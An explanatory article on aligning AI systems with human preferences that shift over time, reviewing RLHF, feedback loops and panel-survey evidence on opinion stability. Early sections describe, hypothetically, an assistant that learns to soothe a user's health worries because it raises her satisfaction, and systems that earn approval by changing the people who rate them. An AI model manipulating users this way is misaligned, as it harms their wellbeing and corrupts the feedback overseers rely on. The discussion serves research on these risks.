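# Aligning AI to preferences that change over time and under AI influence

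## What it means to align AI to preferences that change

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people want. Most methods train a system to satisfy a record of what some people preferred at some time. But people's preferences change, and using an AI system may be one cause. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem through the example of Alice.

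Alice has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and tells it to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard these instructions and help her order fast food.

The assistant cannot follow both instructions. If it refuses to order the food, it sides with the earlier Alice against the present one, and if it orders the food, it does the reverse. This is a little like a dispute between two people, except that the assistant can affect what Alice later wants. In a second version of the story, the developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health raises satisfaction more than continually encouraging good habits. So it soothes her, and Alice ends up eating badly and really is satisfied, though the Alice who gave the first instruction might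 have been horrified.

### How preferences enter training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to use human preferences to shape the behaviour of a language model (a system that generates text). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements, typically choices between two answers to the same prompt, and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number for how good the answer is. Finally, they adjust the language model by trial and error so that its answers score highly on the reward model.

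The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a judge picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A scores one point higher, its chance is about 73%, and at two points higher it is about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula can represent an inconsistent judge, such as one who picks A seven times out of ten.

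However, its score depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who judged or when. Suppose that in January 80 of 100 judges prefer a long answer to a short one, and in December only 20 of 100 do. If a developer pools the two batches, each answer has 100 votes, so the best-fitting scores are equal. They would also be equal if the judges had tossed coins all year, or if half of them had always liked long answers and the other half short ones. A developer who sees only the fitted scores cannot tell these cases apart.

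Carroll and colleagues call this the static-preference assumption. Lambert traces it to the problems researchers designed reinforcement learning to solve, such as games and machine control, where the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. But people's preferences, Lambert writes, "constantly drift throughout their experiences", and may shift even while someone labels a long run of examples that the reward model treats as independent. Other researchers object to the single score itself. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes it as a strong restriction on the form human preferences can take, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) points out that preferences differ between people as well as within one person over time.

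The timing of feedback also matters. People usually rate an answer just after reading it, before they have acted on it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate answers again after a related event, such as a booking. Most changes in their trust ratings were downward, though a sample of eight can only show that such revisions happen.

The assumption that preferences are static affects only part of training. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as arithmetic, where correctness doesn't depend on what anyone prefers. The assumption matters most for tone, caution, length and advice, which are judged mostly by people's preferences.

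A defender of the assumption could say that Alice has one underlying preference, to live well, and that only her circumstances and beliefs vary. Some theorists do hold that preference change is only superficial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) gives several reasons to doubt this, including that children's pleasures give way to adult ones and that it would be odd to explain all of this by new beliefs about the activities. Carroll and colleagues object on practical grounds that even if everyone has one true and fixed reward function (a rule that scores every outcome), recovering it would require either a complete theory of human error or a person in an ideal state of knowledge and calm. Developers have neither, so the preferences they can measure will keep changing, or appearing to change.

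### What counts as a preference

A preference can be defined as a subjective comparison in which someone ranks one thing above another. Researchers can ask people what they prefer (stated preferences) or infer it from what they choose, click or buy (revealed preferences). In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, with no reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far. Critics note that people also have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as which prize they win in a lottery.

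A rater's choice between two AI answers is a stated preference, since the rater is responding to a question and is seldom affected by the result. Clicks in a feed are revealed preferences. A thumbs-up in a chat application is closer to a stated preference, though the user volunteers it.

People's stated preferences often differ from what they do. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) gives the standard explanation that stated preferences lean towards ideals, intentions and socially acceptable answers, while behaviour reflects the constraints of the moment. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) measured both in the same young adults. Participants divided ten coins among kinds of post according to how much of each they wanted to see, and had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. The researchers recorded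 a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news despite giving it one coin or none. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the declared interests of 698 users of a news service with their clicks. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among their declared interests, but the overall mix of clicks matched the profiles only moderately.

Gaps like these can exist without any change in preferences. A reader who lists science as an interest and clicks on celebrity gossip may have done both for ten years. Researchers who ask people about their interests in spring and observe their behavior in autumn could easily mistake this long-standing gap for a change in what people want.

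Preferences are closely related to beliefs, attitudes and values, but any of these can change without the others. A belief is about how things are. An attitude is for or against something and, unlike a preference, doesn't need a comparison. A value is a broad standard, such as security or benevolence, that guides many particular choices. The encyclopedia's example is someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well drop the preference while caring about her teeth as much as before. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) uses "preference" in a wider sense and sorts preferences into layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to values. On this account, Alice may not have changed her mind. She could have had both the want for fast food and the goal of better health from the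 start, with one or the other more prominent at any given time.

Much of the evidence on change nevertheless concerns beliefs, attitudes and values rather than preferences. One reason is that survey researchers have put the same attitude questions to the same people for years, but few have repeatedly asked the same people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers. Another is that reward models do not separate preferences from other influences on judgement. As Carroll and colleagues explain, a model fitted to human judgements absorbs the judges' beliefs, moods and biases along with their preferences, so a changed belief can alter the training signal whether or not it counts as a changed preference. Using evidence about attitudes in place of evidence about preferences can still mislead, because someone may change sides on a tax policy and go on wanting the same kind of answers from an assistant.

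### Three explanations of a changed answer

Carroll and colleagues tell the reader why Alice's preferences changed, but a real assistant might have only her two messages, which would fit at least three explanations.

Alice may be tired and hungry, and tomorrow she will stand by her first instruction. Such temporary variation in a person's answers is called response noise, and it also includes slips and misreadings. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that hunger changes how impatient people are and how they view risk, and that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. The sensible response is to wait, ask again, or average several answers, rather than revise the whole picture of Alice after one evening.

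Averaging works less well when the temporary variation is predictable. Many people would take one apple today over two tomorrow, yet would choose two apples in 51 days over one in 50. If an assistant hears from Alice only at dinner time, its average will reflect what she wants when she is hungry. Her first instruction seems like an attempt to protect herself against this, which is a reason to give it extra weight if noise is the right explanation.

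But perhaps Alice's doctor has told her that the health problem is gone, and she will still want the occasional burger next month. Her preference would then have changed lastingly because of new information, not because of the AI. Age, new roles and other people's example can also change preferences. So can choosing itself, since people often come to value an option more because they picked it, especially if they had no firm preference beforehand. In Alice's case, the assistant ought to update. If it keeps refusing, it holds her to a preference she no longer has, which researchers call lock-in.

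The remaining possibility is that the assistant has spent six months telling Alice not to worry. This is induced preference change, in which the system has helped to produce the request it now receives. If it simply obeys, it can earn approval by changing the person who gives it. Refusing all such requests is no better, because it overrides what Alice wants today and because some influence is welcome, as when people use tutors and therapy chatbots in order to change. The assistant would need to know how the new preference came about and whether that process gives the preference authority. Philosophers call this kind of change legitimate, and they disagree about what qualifies.

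Induced change can be invisible in a person's answers. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against the way someone's preferences would have developed without the system. If Alice would have relaxed about food by herself, and the assistant's reminders kept her strict, then her answers stay the same and the assistant has influenced her all the same. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, build this possibility into a mathematical model of a population with personal assistants. Their simulated users change through random fluctuation, the pull of their neighbours and learning from circumstances, while each assistant draws its user back towards a record of that user's past values. (The random steps in their model accumulate, so they are a source of lasting change and differ from response noise, which has gone by the next time someone asks.)

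Ordinary quality control can detect changes in preference labels but may miss AI's influence on them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes label noise from preference ambiguity, where several answers suit different users, and from annotator drift, where labels change over time. It recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to address drift. But if an annotator's labels change because they talk to chatbots all day, an audit of the labels alone will not reveal the cause.

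The boundaries are also partly a matter of convention. Carroll and colleagues are inclined not to count hunger or a corrected belief as a change in what someone wants, but they leave the question open because current techniques cannot reliably separate such things from preferences. More than one explanation can also apply at once, since Alice could be hungry, in better health and under her assistant's influence on the same evening.

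### The feedback loop

Induced preference change can spread to other people, because user feedback can become training data. Suppose Alice comes to like reassurance and gives a thumbs-up to answers that offer it. The company adds her ratings to its preference dataset and fits a new reward model, which gives reassuring answers slightly higher scores. The next assistant offers reassurance from the first conversation, even to people who never asked for it, and some of them come to like it and rate it highly. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes the same feedback loop for beliefs, in which models learn what people believe, reinforce those beliefs through the text they generate, and learn the reinforced beliefs when developers next train on human data.

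Whether preferences influenced by an AI feed back into its training depends on the product. Lambert notes that many applications now collect preferences from users during everyday use, but that some companies may use them only to compare models. A shorter feedback loop needs no new training, because an assistant with a memory can revise its picture of a user after every conversation. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, that picture lags behind the user's values and also influences them.

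The loop resembles model collapse, the loss of information that occurs when developers train models repeatedly on text from other models. A developer can counter model collapse by keeping old data, filtering out machine-written text or paying people for fresh material. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) explains that these remedies do not carry over because the people who supply the fresh material have themselves been using the models, so a dataset can contain only human judgements and still carry the influence of the last system. The paper also describes the full loop, from model to behaviour and back into training, as unstudied.

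The natural remedy for an out-of-date preference dataset is to collect a new one, but doing so feeds the AI's influence on people's preferences back into its training. Carroll and colleagues add that regular retraining may not help someone whose preferences are already locked in, since that person may just ask for more of the same.

Different parts of the problem need different kinds of evidence. Panel surveys, which ask the same people the same questions repeatedly, can separate response noise from lasting change, and repeated judgements of AI answers can do the same for the data that developers train on. Formal models show which training objectives reward a system for changing people, and simulations test whether a system learns to change simulated people. The most direct way to show that an AI caused a change in real people is an experiment with a comparison group that did not use it.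 Observing deployed systems covers far more people over longer periods, but the causes of any change are usually hard to separate. Which of Alice's preferences should have authority is a philosophical question that data alone cannot answer.

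## Panel surveys and how much recorded change lasts

In January 1980, interviewers for the National Election Studies, a series of American political surveys, asked people how hard the United States should try to get along with Russia. Six months later they asked the same people again. Only about half gave the same answer both times, and nearly a third would have done so by chance. A question about cutting government services produced similar results. Zaller and Feldman consider these figures fairly typical in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992).

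Half of respondents changed their answers about Russia between winter and summer, but hardly any researcher believes that half of the public changed its mind. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about why people contradict themselves in surveys. The argument matters for AI because preference datasets also consist of answers, which may not faithfully report people's preferences.

### Why people contradict themselves

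The bleakest explanation came from the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on many issues and answer almost at random, out of politeness to the interviewer. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes. Converse had answers from the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their 1958 answers should have predicted their 1960 answers better than their 1956 answers did, but both predicted them equally well. Converse reproduced this pattern by assuming that some people never change their answer and everyone else answers at random. This model fit almost perfectly on a question about government and private business in housing and electricity. It fit less well on other questions, and Converse allowed for a small third group who really had changed sides.

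Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed the inconsistency to the questions instead. Someone with a steady opinion can give different answers if the wording and response categories are vague. When Achen estimated this error and corrected Converse's results for it, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared. Well-informed and badly informed people also differed only slightly in how well they coped with the questions, which weakens the case for Converse's division of the public.

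If vague questions are the problem, asking several and averaging the answers should help, because errors in different directions cancel. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged people's answers to several questions on a subject and found the averages more stable than single answers. Suppose ten questions all measure one fixed opinion, each with its own independent error, and answers to any one of them correlate at 0.4 between two surveys. The average of all ten will then correlate at $10 \times 0.4 / (1 + 9 \times 0.4)$, or about 0.87, even though nobody's opinion has become firmer.

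Zaller and Feldman doubted that a person's survey answers reflect a single underlying opinion. They argued that people hold reasons on both sides of most issues and answer by averaging whichever reasons come to mind. Reasons they have used recently are more likely to come to mind. In a 1987 survey, a teacher wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later the same teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Both answers could be sincere, and the teacher need not have gained or lost any reasons in between. When interviewers asked people to think aloud before answering, about three quarters showed some conflict on each of three issues.

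If this is right, the order of questions should affect people's answers, and it does. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the country when that question came first, and 73% were when it followed a question about letting American reporters into Russia.

Converse would expect the contradictions to come mostly from people who know and care little about the issue, and would not expect better questions to make their answers much more consistent. Achen would expect clearer questions to make almost anyone look stable. Zaller and Feldman would expect even well-informed people's answers to follow whatever they have just been thinking about. The success of averaging fits Achen's explanation well but doesn't rule out Zaller and Feldman's, since a person with a stable mix of reasons would also have a stable average.

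In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) think all of these accounts leave something out. They asked people to choose between two imaginary candidates, showed them a few other pairs, and then repeated the first pair. Across 53 surveys of this general kind, an average of 23% of people answered differently the second time. Only moments had passed, so nothing could have happened to change their minds. Almost nobody seems to notice the repetition. In an earlier study with the same design, none of the 9,472 participants mentioned it.

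Improving the wording of four election-survey questions made no significant difference to this rate, and neither did putting the same prompt in front of both questions. Jenke and King conclude that a large part of the inconsistency is randomness in people themselves. In one experiment they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, said that nothing else was known, and asked for votes in four such contests. The best policy is to pick A every time, but 45% of people did not. Over eight experiments like this, about half chose in a way that no fixed rule for picking the better option would produce. (Some of them may simply have liked the idea of a balanced ticket, so the figure may overstate how random people are when they answer a single question.)

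Their own results are partly consistent with Achen's view. Almost nobody contradicted themselves about their gender, while 53% did on a long question that asked them to imagine a seven-point scale of environmental regulation. People also switched less often when they had more time to choose between candidates. With two seconds, about half switched, as they would if they had tossed a coin, and with six seconds 26% did. Among people with no time limit, the rate levelled off at about 22%, however long they took.

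The Bradley–Terry model assumes this kind of randomness. If a judge picks answer A with probability $p$ each time, the chance that two choices disagree is $2p(1-p)$. At a score difference of two points, $p$ is about 0.88, so the judge will contradict themselves about 21% of the time with no change in preference. That is close to the rate Jenke and King measured for imaginary candidates, though repeated moral choices for AI need to be measured separately.

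In all of these theories, a person who gives an unusual answer has not moved to a new position. The next time they are asked, the coin-tosser tosses again, the person with a fixed opinion reports it more accurately, and the teacher draws on another handful of reasons. A researcher can therefore ask how much recorded change lasts without first deciding which theory correctly explains the change that doesn't.

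### A test for whether changes last

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, built such a test from two simple models of a person who answers the same question repeatedly. In the active updating model, the person starts from the previous answer and adds whatever has happened since:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + v_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the answer in wave $t$ and $v_t$ is the new influence. Each answer starts from the previous one, so the influence carries forward. Any move to a new baseline counts as "updating", whether or not the person has learned anything, including a move that an advertiser or a chatbot caused.

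In the settled dispositions model, the person has a fixed tendency $U$ from before the survey began, and new influences only push the answer away from it for a while:

$$y_t = U + v_t$$

Now take someone who answers 2 on a five-point scale in the first wave and 4 in the second. Under active updating, the best guess for the third wave is 4, and the first answer adds nothing. Under settled dispositions, each of the two answers is an equally good clue to $U$, so the best guess is their average, 3. Kiley and Vaisey combine the two predictions in one equation:

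$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \phi\beta y_2 + (1-\phi)\beta y_1$$

The left side is the expected answer in the third wave, and $\phi$ (phi) divides the weight between the two earlier answers. If changes revert, $\phi$ is 0.5 and the two answers count equally, while if changes last, $\phi$ is 1 and only the second answer counts. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, the person in the example is expected to answer 3 if $\phi$ is 0.5, 3.5 if it is 0.75, and 4 if it is 1.

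Of the other two parameters, $\beta$ measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. If people pick at random in every wave, $\beta$ is 0 and the best guess for everyone's third answer is the sample average. The parameter $\alpha$ is a constant for the whole sample.

An item can thus have a low $\phi$ whether people answer it very consistently or keep changing their answers without any lasting shift.

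The test needs three survey waves. With only two, a lasting change looks the same as a passing one, and Kiley and Vaisey warn against drawing any conclusion about lasting change from such data. A developer who compares one batch of ratings from January with one from December has the same problem, even if the same people supplied both.

### How much of the change lasted

Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to the General Social Survey, which asks American adults about politics, religion, family, trust and other topics. Between 2006 and 2014 the survey ran three panels that overlapped in time. Each had its own sample, interviewed three times at intervals of about two years. Kiley and Vaisey used 183 items, including questions about behaviour, such as churchgoing, and scales that combine related questions. For each item they checked whether letting $\phi$ vary, rather than fixing it at 0.5, improved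 the predictions enough to justify the extra parameter.

Seventy-five items, about 40% of the total, show no evidence of updating. They include many on abortion, civil liberties, race, gender and confidence in institutions. Most of the other items show only a little updating, and most estimates of $\phi$ lie between 0.5 and 0.6. Kiley and Vaisey estimate that on most items fewer than 1% of people changed lastingly, and that no more than 5% did on any item.

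One of their examples is a yes-or-no survey question about whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant through rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered in all three waves, 257 changed their answer between the first and the second. If all these changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, should give the new answer again in the third wave. This holds whichever way a person usually leans, because their unusual answer is equally likely to have come first or second. In the third wave, 147 people gave the new answer again, which is 18 more than expected by chance, or 0.8% of the sample.

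The subtraction probably undercounts the people who changed for good, because it calculates the 129 as if all 257 had changed temporarily. If 37 people changed for good and the other 220 behaved as the settled model predicts, then 37 plus half of 220 gives the observed 147. On this reading, 1.6% of the sample changed for good between the first two waves, twice the published figure. That is still small next to the 11% who gave a different answer, and this item had more evidence of updating than three quarters of the others.

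If Alice were a typical respondent, the average of her past answers would usually predict her next answer better than her latest one alone. Some of the exceptions suggest that requests for fast food may not follow the same pattern as opinions about abortion.

### Where lasting change does occur

Changes in behaviour last more often than changes in private opinions. Someone who starts going to church or to a bar meets people there who become a reason to keep going. A gun stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it. Kiley and Vaisey see the same difference in politics. Belonging to a party is partly public, and people who switch parties tend to stay with the new party, while people who describe themselves as more liberal or conservative than in the previous survey tend to drift back. Alice's eating habits depend partly on her surroundings, such as what is in the fridge, so a change in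 them could plausibly outlast a change in her views on diet, though no item in the survey tests this directly.

Gay rights are the clearest case of people changing their minds, as responses to all six questions on the subject show updating. During the years the panels covered, Barack Obama and other Democratic leaders endorsed gay marriage, and some leading Republicans moved the same way. Kiley and Vaisey think this publicity made people unusually open to revising their views.

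Support for legal marijuana was rising in the same period, but the panels show much less updating on that issue. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that the rise came mainly from cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger people with other views take their place. A population's preferences can therefore change a lot while hardly anyone changes their mind. An assistant that deferred to the new majority on marijuana would often be wrong about its older users, whereas many of those users had changed their minds about gay marriage.

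Survey answers can change because the thing being asked about has changed, even if the people have not. The item with the highest $\phi$ asks how much confidence people have in the leaders of the executive branch of the federal government. Its $\phi$ was 0.95 in the 2008–2012 panel, when a new president took office between the first two waves, and 0.57 in the next panel, when Obama was in office throughout. The wording stayed the same, but in the earlier panel it referred to two different administrations. Surveys that ask about "your AI assistant" will have the same problem whenever the company replaces the model.

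Of the 108 items with some evidence of updating, 22 showed a consistent difference by age and 86 did not. Younger respondents updated more on 14 of the 22. On political ideology and on whether most people can be trusted, there was no sign of updating after age 30. Older respondents updated more on the other eight items. For example, they made more lasting changes in their views on whether ageing parents should live with their children, perhaps because they were facing the question themselves.

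### A second analysis of the same surveys

The original test compares models only by how well they predict the third answer. It gets little information from people who give the same answer twice and then a different one. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) replaced the test with structural equation models, which are fitted to all the averages, variances and covariances in the three waves at once.

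The main clue to whether changes last is how closely answers in the first wave correlate with those in the third. If people return to a fixed baseline, answers four years apart should be as similar as answers two years apart. If changes accumulate, similarity should fade with time. In a simple version of the updating model, a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring waves becomes 0.64 between the first and the third. Converse had used the same comparison half a century earlier. Vaisey and Kiley fitted four models with updating and two without. Some of the updating models also included a fixed personal tendency, because a question that someone always misreads in the same way would otherwise look like a settled opinion.

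Vaisey and Kiley also analyzed the three panels separately, for a total of 536 combinations of item and panel. A settled model did better in 71% of them and an updating model in 16%, with no clear difference in the rest. The settled model did better in all three panels on 69 items. The updating model did so on only three, which concern reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar. They find the gun item reassuring, since people who get a gun tend to keep it. An even simpler model, with no updating and no shift in the average answer, fitted 83% of the combinations acceptably.

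This checks the method more than it independently confirms the result, because both analyses use the same interviews. Splitting the data into separate panels also makes rare changes harder to detect, and for 58 items the favoured model differed between panels. Some of these differences probably reflect events that occurred during only one of the panels. Others may have arisen because a few people were changing and the samples were too small to detect it reliably.

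### What the test can miss

Measurement error looks just like a change that reverts, so it pulls $\phi$ towards 0.5. The pull can be strong. Let $S$ be the variance of people's underlying opinions in the first wave, $V$ the variance of the lasting changes between waves and $N$ the variance of the noise. If everyone follows the updating model and the noise is independent each time, then

$$\phi = \frac{SV + NS + NV}{SV + 2NS + NV}$$

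Without noise, this equals 1. With $S = 1$, $V = 0.1$ and $N = 0.5$, it is about 0.57, in the range that Kiley and Vaisey found for most items. Yet everybody in this hypothetical population is changing permanently, a little at a time, and after twenty years the accumulated changes would have as much variance as the original differences between people. The same value of $\phi$ could come from a few people who change a lot or from many who change slightly, and the claim that fewer than 1% of people change assumes something like a few people changing a lot.

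Averaging related questions can tell the two apart, at least for some subjects, because it reduces the noise. In the imaginary population, a scale of six questions with independent errors would raise $\phi$ from 0.57 to about 0.70. Kiley and Vaisey had scales for abortion, civil liberties, gender roles and several other subjects, and found that averaging made people look more consistent but did not affect the estimates of updating. Widespread slow change is therefore unlikely on those subjects over four years. It remains possible on subjects with no scale, and panels lasting decades are better suited to detecting it.

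A more serious gap for the study of AI is that the test doesn't detect changes that everybody shares. If some new influence moved every respondent half a point up the scale between the second and third waves, the constant $\alpha$ would rise by half a point and $\phi$ would stay the same. If the influence drew everyone towards the middle but preserved their order, $\beta$ would absorb the change. One might expect both effects when millions of people consult the same few assistants. The later models can represent a shift in the average, though they fit most items from 2006 to 2014 without one. But a shift in the average would not show what caused it, since a recession or a court ruling can also move everyone.

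The two-year gap also limits what counts as lasting. A preference that someone held firmly and acted on every day for eight months would register as noise if it came and went between interviews or coincided with only one of them. An assistant that people use daily would still have good reason to respect that preference. If people's opinions really changed, but so often that they had usually changed again by the next wave, their answers would look the same as settled opinions with a lot of noise.

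Taking part in a survey can change people's answers, which researchers call panel conditioning. A question about affirmative action may lead someone to read up on it and form a firmer view, which then carries over into later waves. This would raise $\phi$, and Kiley and Vaisey accept it as real change, though the rate would then be too high for people who are never interviewed. The opposite effect is more troublesome, because some respondents may hide a change by repeating their old answer to seem consistent. Kiley and Vaisey doubt that many did, since people contradicted themselves so often. They could not rule out either effect, and an assistant that keeps asking its user about the same preference might produce both.

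People also drop out of panels. If those who stay have steadier opinions than those who leave, the survey will underestimate change. Vaisey and Kiley used weights to adjust for dropouts, but weights cannot correct for causes of dropout that nobody measured. Jenke and King avoid the problem by repeating the question within a single sitting, so their method measures noise well but cannot detect lasting change.

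The interviews ended in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT was released, and the respondents were all American adults. Their answers provide a rough baseline for how rarely adults changed their opinions for good before chatbots were widely used. Vaisey and Kiley stress that opinions settled during those years could still change if circumstances did. The lasting changes they found seemed to follow major public events rather than small changes in people's lives. Regular conversation with an AI system is neither kind of change, so the old rates are a poor guide to its effects.

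## Longer panels, basic values and economic preferences

Four years may be too short to catch slow change. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) therefore uses six household panels from five countries, which interview the same people repeatedly. The panels supplied 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar things, covering periods of 3 to 36 years.

Lersch described each person's answers over time as a straight line with some scatter around it. The line's level reflects the views the person already held when they joined the survey, and the line can rise, fall or stay flat. Unlike the active updating model, a sloping line allows for experiences that take effect slowly, such as a childhood that shapes someone's views on family only after they have a family of their own.

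Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues found in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that sloping lines did best on 297 items and a fixed level did best on 112, with no clear winner on the rest. But on average, people changed by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, which is about 0.07 of a point on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of one point.

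### How much people change

Edelmann and colleagues think that Lersch and the earlier researchers hardly disagree, since both found small but lasting change on most items. The dispute arose because both sides classified each item as either changing or not changing. With enough respondents and enough years, nearly every item is classified as changing.

They measured the amount of change instead. They fitted Lersch's lines and took the value of each line at the middle of that person's years in the survey. The share of all variation in answers that these fixed values explain is $V_D$, the stable differences between people. They then let the lines slope, and the extra share explained is $V_C$, the lasting change. The remainder is fluctuation, which includes response noise. Their main measure leaves the fluctuation out:

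$$\omega = \frac{V_C}{V_C + V_D}$$

Across 609 items from seven surveys in five countries, stable differences typically account for 55–70% of the variation, fluctuation for 22–37% and lasting change for 3–8%. The median $\omega$ is 0.094 and the highest is 0.26. Individual items differ a good deal, as these examples show (rounding keeps some rows from adding up to 100%):

| Item | Stable differences | Lasting change | Fluctuation |
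|---|---|---|---|
| Should government do more or less? (US) | 62% | 0% | 37% |
| Legal marijuana (US) | 78% | 3% | 20% |
| Legal abortion after rape (US) | 77% | 11% | 13% |
| Confidence in the executive branch (US) | 56% | 17% | 27% |
| Importance of money (Britain) | 67% | 16% | 16% |
| Importance of good friends (Britain) | 66% | 16% | 17% |

Compared with most survey questions, the two British items come closer to measuring preferences and show more lasting change. Evidence about political opinions may therefore understate how much people's priorities in their own lives change.

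Changes that account for only a few per cent of the variation can also be larger than that share suggests. Suppose everyone moves steadily by half a standard deviation between the first and last of three interviews, half of them up and half down. The average change is zero, and because variance is calculated from squared distances, the movement accounts for only about 4% of it. Edelmann and colleagues say they cannot distinguish many small changes from a few large ones.

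The abortion figure is harder to reconcile with Kiley and Vaisey's estimate that about 1% of respondents changed for good on that question. One likely reason is that a line fitted to three answers tilts towards a stray first or last answer, so the method probably counts some noise as lasting change. It also misses some changes because it assumes steady movement in one direction. If someone adopts a new view for eight years and then returns to the old one, the method counts most of that episode as fluctuation. Another version of *Quantifying the Importance of Change* considers non-linear change and draws the same conclusion from 610 items.

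Unlike the $\phi$ test, this method can detect a shift that everybody shares, since each person's slope includes the average slope. $\omega$ also tends to be higher when people are followed for longer. When Edelmann and colleagues dropped everyone's last interview and refitted the lines, $\omega$ was lower for nearly all the items they could compare. Even so, the longest-running questions tend to have low values, apparently because surveys have kept asking about subjects on which people rarely change.

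On more than 80% of 183 American items, lasting change made up a larger share of the systematic variation among people without a college degree than among graduates. Age or social class might explain the difference, and most of the gaps were small. Still, a developer whose raters are mostly graduates could get steadier judgements than the public would give.

### Basic values and life events

One might expect values to be more stable than opinions because they are broader. Researchers often use Shalom Schwartz's scheme of ten basic values in four groups. Conservation covers order, politeness and tradition, and its opposite is openness to change. Self-transcendence means care for other people and nature, and its opposite is self-enhancement, the pursuit of success and power.

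*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) followed 242 German peace activists and sympathisers from 1999, when their average age was 28, to 2017. On a scale from 0 to 8, their average rating of conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16. Openness to change fell from 4.76 to 4.58 over ten years, then returned to 4.76, so comparing only the first and last interviews would show no change.

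Differences between people accounted for 55–58% of the variation in these ratings, and individual trends over time for only about 3–6%. Edelmann and colleagues found similar proportions with different questions and a different sample. Highly educated activists are an unusual group, but a representative sample of 19,566 Germans also moved towards conservation and self-transcendence and away from self-enhancement as they aged. Their openness to change simply declined.

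Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, studied 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 between 2008 and 2019. Participants' values kept changing into late adulthood, though faster among the young, and there were few differences between generations. An earlier analysis of the same panel found several such differences, but it used only the 1,599 people who answered every time. People who care strongly about others may be more willing to keep filling in questionnaires, which could have distorted the earlier result.

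Whether age or generation explains the difference matters for prediction. Today's young users will eventually resemble today's older ones if people come to value order as they get older, but not if the younger generation values it less throughout life.

Smallenbroek and Stanciu also collect retest correlations from shorter studies, which average 0.75 after six weeks and 0.56 after one to two years. Among the German activists, interviews three and a half years apart correlated at between 0.48 and 0.69. The comparison is rough because the samples and questionnaires differ, but much of the disagreement between a person's earlier and later answers seems to appear early, with slow growth after that. This is the pattern to expect if people fluctuate around fairly settled values.

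Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, tested whether six major life events cause lasting change in political views: marriage, the end of a marriage, a first child, a first job, unemployment and retirement. The study used 40 measures of political views from four panels in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. For each event, Keskintürk compared the change among people who went through it with the change over the same period among similar people who had not. This comparison removes the effect of elections and other news that reached both groups, provided that their views would otherwise have changed in parallel.

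The median effect was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 240 estimates, 43 were statistically distinguishable from zero, and their median was 0.03. The main exception was a first job, which moved some attitudes to immigration by 0.08 to 0.10 and lowered trust in other people. These effects were mostly larger among people with little interest in politics.

People's answers changed during these years, and in a third of the individual trajectories the fitted change was more than a quarter of the scale. Some of that is noise, because Keskintürk fitted a separate line to each person's few answers. These events explain little of whatever real change remains. So if Alice has a baby, her assistant can reasonably expect new questions about sleep, but it has little reason to revise what it believes about her politics.

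### Risk, patience and generosity

Economic models often treat people's attitudes to risk, waiting and sharing as fixed. Researchers measure these attitudes by asking people to describe themselves or by giving them tasks, such as choosing between two lotteries. How stable the attitudes appear depends heavily on the method.

The largest synthesis, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), covers 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 people. Reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error, was an estimated 0.61 when people rated their own willingness to take risks, 0.60 when they reported how often they did risky things, and 0.25 when they did tasks designed to measure risk preference. Two rounds of a typical task would correlate at only about 0.25 even if nobody's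 attitude had changed. The reliability of reported behaviour ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks.

Retest correlations fell as the interval between tests grew, especially for the two kinds of self-report. People's ratings of their own willingness to take risks were most stable in middle age.

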